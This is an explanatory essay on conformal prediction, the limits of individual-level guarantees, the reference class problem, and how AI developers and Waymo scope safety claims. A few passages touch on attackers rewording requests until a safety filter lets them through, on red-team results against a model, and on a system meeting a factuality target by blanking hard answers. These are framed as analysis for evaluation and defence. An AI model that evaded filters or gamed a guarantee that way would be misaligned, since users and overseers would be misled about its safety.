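*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell a patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. In split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, the doctor fits a model to some past patients and tests it on, say, 99 others. The size of each error is that patient's score. For 90% coverage, the doctor takes the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, which might be 6 mmHg. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the doctor reports a range of 6 to 18 mmHg.

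The new patient also has a score, which nobody knows yet. If this patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the patients' scores. So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true result. With *n* held-out cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the doctor uses the score ranked (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

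The argument requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. The model doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor model has larger errors and so gives wider ranges. When the method predicts a label instead of a number, it outputs a set of labels. A conformal filter for chatbot replies might output "safe", "harmful" or both, and the output is correct if it includes the true label.

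The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples that the doctor might have drawn. Vovk (2012) calculates how far coverage can fall below 90% for a single sample in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. With 99 held-out patients, about one sample in twenty gives a true coverage below 85%. With 999 patients, that threshold rises to about 88%.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

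The guarantee that the doctor gets is marginal coverage. Writing *X* for what is known about a new case, *Y* for the true outcome and *C*(*X*) for the reported range or set, it is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution of the data.

A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which fixes the patient's own characteristics, *x*:

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every *x*.

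The first formula can hold when the second fails badly. In a clinic with 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, the ranges might contain the truth for 860 of the easy cases (95.6%) and only 40 of the hard ones (40%). The total is 900 out of 1,000, which meets the 90% guarantee. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the doctor's statements are always wrong for patients under 25 but right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at the guaranteed level.

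Vovk found this kind of imbalance in a spam filter. He set a target miss rate of 5%, calibrated on 999 messages and tested on 1,000 others, repeating the experiment with eight random splits. On average, the filter missed the true label for 5.75% of all messages, close to the target, but for 3.64% of genuine emails and 9.06% of spam. When he calibrated the two kinds of message separately, the rates were 5.10% for genuine emails and 5.15% for spam. The increase for genuine emails matters because losing a real message usually does more harm than letting some spam through. Vovk points out that one can set a stricter target for one kind of message than for the other.

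### Why no method can cover every case

Suppose a company calibrates a filter on 1,000 sampled conversations. One user's conversation is so unusual that its exact text has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning up each time the company samples a conversation. Two possible worlds are identical except that the chatbot's reply in this conversation is safe in one and harmful in the other.

The calibration sample has at most a one-in-a-million chance of containing that conversation, so in practice the filter has the same data in both worlds and gives the same answer. To guarantee 90% coverage for every conversation in every possible world, it must include "harmful" at least 90% of the time to be right in the second world and, by the same reasoning, "safe" at least 90% of the time. It must therefore answer "safe or harmful" in at least about 80% of samples, which gives the user no information.

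The result is worse for numerical predictions. In the second world the outcome can be arbitrarily far away, so any finite range can miss it. Vovk proved that a method with conditional coverage must give infinitely long ranges at least 1 − α of the time, at almost every *x* that has no chance of recurring exactly. He built on an earlier version that Lei and Wasserman proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

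Each condition of the theorem suggests a way out:

- The guarantee has to hold for every distribution. If nearby cases are known to have similar outcomes, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the sample grows. But a vulnerable user may resemble others in every recorded way and still react very differently.
- The sample is finite, so a result that holds only in the limit doesn't contradict the theorem.
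- The case must have practically no chance of recurring. If thousands of users press the same button in an app, the company can calibrate on that button alone, but long conversations almost never repeat word for word.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would avoid the theorem's limits: 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 1% of the population. A crude way to provide it is to use ranges that miss only 0.1% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most 10%. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group whose share is at least δ.

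The drawback is that a range with 99.9% coverage is about twice as wide as one with 90% coverage if the errors follow a bell curve, and much wider if large errors are common. The method also needs at least 999 held-out cases, because with fewer the range is infinite. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous data, essentially no method can do better than this crude one. The guarantee must hold for every group, including groups nobody has thought of, and a finite sample of people who are all different cannot rule out that the misses are concentrated in one of them.

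### Groups named in advance

A developer who lists the groups first can guarantee coverage for every group by calibrating separately within each one, as Vovk did with spam. Each group needs its own held-out data. Nine held-out members are formally enough for 90% coverage, but the range then depends on the single largest error among the nine. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 examples.

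Finding 100 members of a group that makes up one in 1,000 users takes a random sample of about 100,000 users. Combining characteristics requires even more data. Ten yes-or-no facts about a user define 1,024 groups, so collecting 100 cases from each would take more than 100,000 cases even if all the groups were the same size.

Groups can also overlap. A 17-year-old who writes about self-harm belongs to at least two. Barber and colleagues' method gives each person the widest range that any of their sufficiently large groups requires. Whether those ranges are useful depends on how flexible the list of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of people whom the groups can divide up in every possible way. If each group is everyone within some distance of a given point, the dimension is the number of recorded characteristics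 plus one. It is 15 for 14 characteristics, which a large sample can handle, but 3,001 if software represents each conversation as 3,000 numbers. Once the dimension reaches about twice the sample size, the guarantee again requires ranges as wide as those needed to cover every possible group.

Multicalibration applies the same idea to predicted probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among all the people to whom it assigns a 1% risk, about 1% have the outcome. Multicalibration, as defined in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), requires this to hold within every group in a chosen collection.

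In an invented example, a model assigns a 1% yearly risk of harm to each of 10,000 users, and 100 of them come to harm. The prediction matches the overall rate, but it is too low for the 500 users under 18, 20 of whom come to harm, a rate of 4%. A multicalibration algorithm would raise the prediction for these minors towards 4% and lower it for the others to about 0.8%, then look for another group and prediction level where the predicted and observed rates differ. Each sufficiently large correction makes the model more accurate overall, so the process eventually stops.

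Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that an algorithm can do this efficiently for any collection of large groups, and that the resulting model only has to be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. The groups must be large because the corrections depend on observed rates, which are less precise in small groups. Even among 500 minors, 20 harms give an observed rate of 4% but are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2.5% to 6%. The 4% is also an average, and some of those minors may face a far higher risk.

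### What a guaranteed answer from a language model means

A language model can give an unlimited number of different answers, so listing a set that contains the right one is seldom practical. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete doubtful claims instead. Their system splits an answer into separate claims and scores the model's confidence in each. Human annotators check the claims in answers to a set of calibration questions, and the researchers find the lowest confidence threshold for each answer that leaves only true claims. They then take a quantile of these thresholds, just as the doctor took a quantile of the errors, and delete any claim in a new answer that scores below it.

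With GPT-4, this method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on general-knowledge questions and from 75% to 95% on maths problems. It kept most of the original claims. It works with any model and needs few annotated examples.

An 80% guarantee means that the shortened answer to a new question has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims, provided the question is drawn from the same source as the calibration questions. The chance can be lower for a question about a particular obscure person. An answer with every claim deleted also counts as correct, so the system can meet its target by giving blank replies to hard questions, such as one about a rare illness. A factual answer can also be unsafe. The dieting advice in Kempermann and colleagues' example could pass this test with no claims deleted and still endanger a 17-year-old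 recovering from anorexia.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, bring the guarantee closer to the individual prompt. Let *V* be 1 if an answer passes the factual check and 0 if it doesn't. Their condition is

E[*f*(*X*) × (*V* − (1 − α(*X*)))] = 0

for every function *f* in a class chosen in advance. If *f* is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, the formula says that medical answers pass as often, on average, as the system promised for them. Other functions can give more weight to longer prompts or rarer topics. The allowed error rate α(*X*) can also vary between prompts, so the system can promise 70% on a hard question instead of deleting almost the whole answer. The user then at least knows which answers to trust less. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes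 weighted conditions like this one as a partial way round the impossibility theorem. The way round is partial because no weight function for a particular person helps unless someone has included it in the class.

Another approach penalises uneven coverage without naming any groups. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) treats the miss rate as varying from case to case and aims to control its overall size, using a measure that gives large values extra weight. One such measure is the root mean square, which is 19% for the clinic's miss rates of 4.4% and 60%, compared with 10% if everyone faced the same rate. A 12% limit on the root mean square would rule out the clinic's ranges, even though their average miss rate is acceptable. Because of the impossibility theorem, such methods have to use a relaxed version of the individual miss rates.

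Chains of reasoning need a different notion of correctness, because deleting one step of a proof can leave later steps true but unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore judges the remaining steps together rather than claim by claim. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) applies conformal methods to the opening part of a model's reasoning. A system that returns a set of possible answers can include only answers that the model generates. If the model never produces a correct answer to 10% of the questions, no selection from its answers can reach 95% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem.

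### When users or attackers change the mix

None of these guarantees hold once new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) makes this point about conformal prediction in general. The clinic's figures show how quickly coverage can fall. The last column assumes the doctor had calibrated easy and hard cases separately.

| Share of hard cases among new patients | Coverage, one calibration for all | Coverage, separate calibrations |
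|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the calibration data | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 68% | 90% |
| 100% | 40% | 90% |

Guarantees for named groups still hold when the proportions of those groups change. This is a strong practical reason to calibrate by group, since the proportions will change if, for example, a chatbot becomes popular with teenagers. The guarantees no longer hold when the cases within a group change, such as when hard cases become harder. They also don't carry over to a new version of the model, because the old scores describe the old model's errors.

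Attackers are the worst case for a conformal filter because they can keep rewording a request until the filter wrongly lets it through. Every successful attack is a request the filter got wrong, so the filter's coverage on these requests is zero, whatever its coverage on ordinary traffic.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, does not assume exchangeability. It makes the next prediction set a little wider after each miss and a little narrower after each hit, so the long-run miss rate approaches the target even if an adversary chooses the cases. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the method can miss every case for a week and offset those misses later with sets so wide that they can't miss. The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction, and a chatbot company rarely finds out what happened to a user after the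 conversation ended.

### One person, many classes

Group guarantees require a choice of which groups to cover, and the data alone can't settle that choice. The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Any individual has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, whose frequencies can conflict. In his hypothetical example, nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

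*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a newer example. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid and the rest sneaked in. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 10% if we class him with the Scouts and 33% if we class him with the Canadians.

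These counts happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups, and only Alfred does. If 20 people had paid, the counts wouldn't tell us whether Alfred was one of them. Still, the example shows that combining several classes can reveal more than picking one.

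The problem can look like a defect of the frequency interpretation, which defines probability as a rate within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of all the main rivals share it:

- On the classical interpretation, probability is the share of equally possible cases, which depends on how one divides up the cases. Two coin tosses have three outcomes if we count heads and four if we record the order.
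- On the logical interpretation, it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, so we have to choose which evidence to include.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and the same event belongs to many set-ups, described in more or less detail.
- On the subjectivist interpretation, it is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent beliefs will do, they are a poor guide to action. If beliefs should follow observed frequencies, the believer has to choose which frequencies.

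Hájek argues that probability is always relative to a condition, so "the probability that Alfred paid" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point. This removes the question of which probability is the real one, but he concedes that it doesn't tell anyone which condition to use when making a decision. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine, where treating a patient's risk as a degree of belief doesn't settle which facts should determine that belief.

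The problem also arises in real medical risk prediction. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid risk models, each accurate for groups, can give very different estimates for the same patient. He argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

### Whether an individual risk exists at all

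*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) considers how an insurer could estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within the next year. The insurer can match Sam with other people by age, sex and smoking, then add diet and exercise. Each new fact changes the estimate and shrinks the class of matching people, until it contains only Sam. Dawid sees little evidence that the estimates converge to a stable "deep" risk before the data run out. With enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1.

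More data about the same person doesn't necessarily help, because it can put them in several reference classes at once. Dawid imagines a student who has failed half of his other exams and is about to sit a statistics exam that only a tenth of students fail. Both rates are relevant, and neither uses all the information.

Dawid then takes individual forecasts as given and tests them against group frequencies, rather than deriving individual risks from those frequencies. A forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where it rains every other day is right on average, but fails a check of the odd days alone. Dawid requires a forecaster to pass every such check that uses only the information available when making the forecast. Two forecasters with the same information who both pass all these checks must eventually agree.

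This agreement comes surprisingly close to defining an individual risk, but it holds only in the limit, so it never fixes the figure for one particular day or person. No procedure is guaranteed to pass all the checks, either. The figure also depends on the information used, so a forecaster who also knows the wind speed will correctly give different probabilities. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though he would keep the term for forecasts that state what information they use and have a good record.

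Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about systems that make predictions for many people. If two models disagree about a large number of users, those users form a reference class, and their outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. For example, if one model gives 2,000 users an average risk of 1% and another gives them 5%, the first predicts 20 harms and the second 100. If 90 occur, the first model needs correcting. Repeating this comparison and correction leaves no large group on which two equally well-supported models differ much. The method can't resolve a disagreement about one person. It also needs outcomes for each user, which a developer doesn't have if it studies conversations without account identifiers.

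### A class that is good enough for the decision

You can often make a decision without identifying a single right class. A precaution that costs *c* and would prevent a harm of size *H* is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds *c*/*H*, so conflicting estimates of the risk matter only if they fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

The invented teenager who did homework with a chatbot and also wrote to it about self-harm had a yearly risk of at least one bad reply of 1.4%, 7%, 20% or 95%, depending on the class used. Asking the teenager directly how they are and offering a helpline takes little effort. If that is worth doing at any risk above 1%, it is worth doing whichever of the four classes is used.

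Contacting a parent is a more serious step. If the threshold for it is 10%, the rates for minors and for people who have long conversations about self-harm are high enough, but the rates for all users and for homework users are too low. To be cautious, the company could use the highest rate among the teenager's classes, much as Barber and colleagues' method uses the widest range. But the rate for all minors is 20%, so the same rule would have the company contact the parents of every user under 18. If the company finds this absurd, it has to decide that what a user writes about self-harm is more relevant than their age, and defend that choice with evidence about self-harm, because no theorem determines which class is more relevant.

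## Stating the scope of a safety claim: the EU AI Act, safety cases and Waymo

A company that can't guarantee anything about an individual user can still state the scope of its safety claim, meaning the users, product version and period its figure covers. AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much of this to publish. Other safety-critical industries have long had methods for stating scope, and European law will soon require it for some AI systems.

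### Instructions for use under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's official text, requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe risks from normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used.

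Suppose a tool that scores recorded job interviews wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants. The rate could be 24% for the one in twenty who stammer and 4% for everyone else. An employer who saw only the average would underestimate the risk to applicants who stammer, which is almost five times the average.

Article 13 has gaps even here. The provider is the first to judge whether reporting the 24% is "appropriate". The instructions go to the employer, and the article gives applicants no right to see them. Article 13 also doesn't mention margins of error, so a provider could report the 24% without revealing that it came from 6 rejections among 25 people.

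Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to consider whether the system is likely to harm "persons under the age of 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it chooses beforehand, but Article 9 doesn't require it to publish a harm rate for children. If the provider finds a foreseeable risk to children's health, safety or rights, however, Article 13 requires it to describe in the instructions the circumstances that could lead to that risk.

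These high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

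A general chatbot such as ChatGPT belongs to neither group, even though people in crisis confide in it, because the classification depends largely on the purpose the provider intends. An app that a company sells as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants can turn it into a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. But a teenager who starts talking to a homework chatbot about suicide doesn't change its intended purpose.

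Some lighter duties cover general chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, as the European Commission explains. Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them. Neither requires a harm rate for any group of users.

### Safety cases

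A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a definition that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator.

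Suppose a school wants to buy a homework chatbot, and the seller offers this safety case:

- **Claim:** the chatbot gives a harmful reply in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations about self-harm.
- **Evidence:** it gave none in 3,000 test conversations.
- **Argument:** by the rule of three, that puts the rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- **Context:** left blank.

The arithmetic is correct. But if the seller tested adults in its own app, the argument also depends on the chatbot failing no more often with 12-year-olds using the school's version. The seller has no evidence for that. The school's version may also have a different system prompt, which can change the failure rate several-fold, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1.

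If the seller gave the context as "adults, our own app", the chatbot would be no safer, but the school would know which tests were still needed. The school may assume that the context is its own classrooms if the seller leaves it blank.

Safety cases for advanced AI face the same problem on a larger scale. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four types of argument a developer could make: that its AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Arthur Goemans and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways a hacker could use the model, chooses test tasks that represent each one, and uses the model's failures on those tasks as evidence.

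That argument depends on the configuration tested. A model that fails a hacking task by itself may succeed with better tools, further training or 200 attempts. The result also depends on the tester's skill. Claude Opus 5 resisted nearly all attempts by Gray Swan's older automated attacker but few by the stronger one. A safety case based on the older attacker would have needed to state that its results might not hold against a stronger one.

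Critics have a strong example in Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after some 30 years of successful flying. They relied on a good average record instead of examining one particular danger.

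Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe. This is a good reason to give an AI developer's safety case to outsiders who would benefit from finding a mistake.

A safety case also becomes less certain as it depends on more premises. If it needs ten independent premises and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Nobody estimates the probability of a premise that hasn't been written down, so the author's stated confidence will probably be too high.

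### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are ready for the road. Unlike chatbot companies, it also has a defined set of conditions in which its product is supposed to work, called the operational design domain. This can specify roads, areas, speeds and weather. Waymo's cars are at "Level 4" of a standard automation scale, which means that they do all the driving without human supervision, but only within such limits.

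Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It says they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns below are approximate counts calculated from Waymo's rates.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | The same, human drivers | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
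|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 33 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 4 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 2 | 0 |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles than in the other two cities. By the rule of three, zero crashes are compatible with an underlying rate of up to three over the same distance. A rate that high would still be 70% below the human figure in Los Angeles, but only slightly below it in Austin and above it in Atlanta, so the Atlanta result doesn't rule out that Waymo is worse than human drivers there.

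The percentages also depend on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo's injury-crash rate is higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but its reduction relative to human drivers is larger in Atlanta (87% against 71%) because human drivers there crash much more often.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar overall pattern over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Results for these police-reportable crashes varied widely by city. Waymo had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

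The institute could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive, and Waymo's competitors don't volunteer that figure, so nobody outside those companies can tell how often their cars crash per mile.

Waymo is fairly open about what its comparison leaves out. It covers only surface streets, not freeways, and its cities get little snow. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. It counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car, so it would leave out a crash in which another driver swerved to avoid the car and hit a lamp post. The omission of freeways matters because in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software in up to 3,871 vehicles that might drive into freeway construction zones, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction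 Zones* (2026), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past.

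Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. It installed a fix in all affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on 10 December. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo said when it announced the recall that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers.

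Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to preliminary findings by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software fix for the August fault would not have prevented this incident, because a person made the error.

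On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

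The incident rate could have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since has been much longer. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 30 in the next 35 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two thirds. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual change. Even so, a fix that worked fully should have brought the rate close to zero.

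### A passenger, a city and a schoolchild

Waymo can have both an excellent crash record and a serious problem with school buses because illegally passing a bus doesn't count as a crash unless the car hits something. Even if one of the incidents had injured a child, Waymo's injury crash rate would have changed little. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, or roughly 14 million in the seven weeks when they received the 12 citations. One such crash would have added 0.07 injury crashes per million miles for that period, about a tenth of Waymo's usual 0.67.

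Passengers can learn the most from the crash figures. At Waymo's average rate, about one five-mile trip in 300,000 involves a crash that injures somebody, compared with one in 53,000 for human drivers. This is only a rough guide to a passenger's own risk, because the injured person may be outside the car, some miles are driven with no passenger aboard, and the comparison excludes freeway trips.

A city can use the same figures to estimate the overall effect of allowing the cars. It can also narrow the conditions in which they drive. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during certain hours, and Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. But in Austin, Waymo has 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so if a pause shifted a million miles from Waymo to average human drivers, the city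 could expect two or three more injury crashes. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger to children, which the crash rate doesn't measure.

For a child getting off a bus, the relevant denominator is the number of times a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus, which Waymo's recall report doesn't give. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence about how dangerous each violation is. If none of the 25 violations in Austin and Atlanta ended in a collision, the true chance of a collision could still be as high as 11% per violation.

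Human drivers pass school buses too, as five did on 12 January, and Waymo's cars may do so less often. But one software release can give thousands of Waymo cars the same fault, whereas human drivers' faults vary from person to person. A child whose bus stops on a busy Waymo route could be exposed to that fault repeatedly. The millions of safe miles the cars drove before August 2025 are no evidence against a fault introduced by that month's software.

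### Rewriting a vague claim

An AI company could publish the sentence "harmful replies are below 0.01%" without stating any of these limits. The table below shows how a fictional study-app company might state them.

| Field | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Unit and outcome | One randomly chosen reply from each of 120,000 users. A harmful reply gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. |
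| Population | Users in the United Kingdom who gave their age as 18 or over and wrote in English |
| Configuration | Version 4 of the app, with its own system prompt and its self-harm filter switched on |
| Period | 1–30 September 2026. The claim lapses when the model, prompt or filter changes. |
| Attacker effort | Ordinary use only. In a separate test, skilled testers obtained a harmful reply within 15 attempts in 8 of 100 scenarios. |
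| Uncertainty | 4 harmful replies, or 0.003%, with a 95% interval from 0.001% to 0.009% |
| Exclusions | Voice chats, uploaded files, deleted conversations, and harm that builds up over several replies |
| Worst-off group measured | Conversations that mention self-harm: 12 harmful replies in a separate sample of 3,000, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 0.7% |

The original claim is true of the average reply in this sample. But the rate of harmful replies is about 120 times higher for someone who mentions self-harm. If failures were independent, that person would have an 18% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply in 50.

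Some entries reflect choices that could have been made differently. Sampling one reply per user makes the replies nearly independent and the interval more trustworthy, but it gives a user who wrote once the same weight as one who wrote 5,000 times. The interval also assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader caught only 90% of harmful replies, the upper end would rise from 0.0085% to 0.0095%, still just below the claimed 0.01%. If it caught 80%, the upper end would exceed 0.01%, and the company could no longer make its claim with the same confidence.

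The company can publish the full table for deployers and a shorter version for everybody else:

> In September 2026, about 0.003% of replies to UK adults (at most 0.009%) gave unsafe help with self-harm. In conversations that mentioned self-harm, the figure was 0.4%. These figures exclude voice chats, uploaded files and deliberate attacks. We have no estimate for users under 18.

A parent of a 15-year-old would learn more from the last sentence than from any of the percentages.

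### Objections to scoped claims

Figures for small groups are unreliable, and the worst of many groups can look bad by chance. Suppose a company measures 20 groups, with 300 replies from each, and the true harm rate is 0.4% in all of them. There is about a 50% chance that at least one group will have four or more harmful replies, an apparent rate of at least 1.3%. Newspapers would report that group as the one in danger. The company can reduce the problem by choosing its groups before looking at the data, publishing uncertainty intervals and repeating the measurement for any group that looks unusually bad. When a group is too small for a useful estimate, the company should say so. Waymo leaves cities without enough miles out of its comparison, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes the omission for a good result.

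Privacy is a harder problem, because a company can't calculate a separate rate for people with eating disorders without a way to identify them. It can avoid building files on users by sorting conversations by subject, or by testing the chatbot on invented people, as Kempermann and colleagues did. The EU's 2026 amendments allow more companies to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and "where strictly necessary", and this may not cover every measurement of harm. It is best to leave very small groups out of public tables, since a figure based on three people in one town could expose them.

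A scoped claim may also help attackers. If a company reveals that its agent is much easier to hijack in a web browser than in a coding tool, an attacker knows where to start. But a deployer needs the same information to decide where to use the agent, and a persistent attacker can often find the weakness by trying both. The company can publish the attack's success rate and the number of attempts while keeping the method secret. If it has no fix yet, it has good reason to tell deployers and regulators before the public.

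The objection that testing costs too much has affected the law most so far, since the burden of compliance was one of the EU's reasons for postponing its high-risk rules. A small company can't test every combination of user, language and configuration, but it can be honest about scope at almost no cost by writing, for example, "we have not tested this with children."

Because exclusions are easy to add, a company could keep adding them until the remaining claim was true. It could leave out teenagers, long conversations and anyone who mentions self-harm, and then report a very low harm rate for everyone else. One remedy is to require the company to state what share of its product's use the exclusions cover, since a rate of 0.003% would be much less reassuring if it left out 40% of all conversations.
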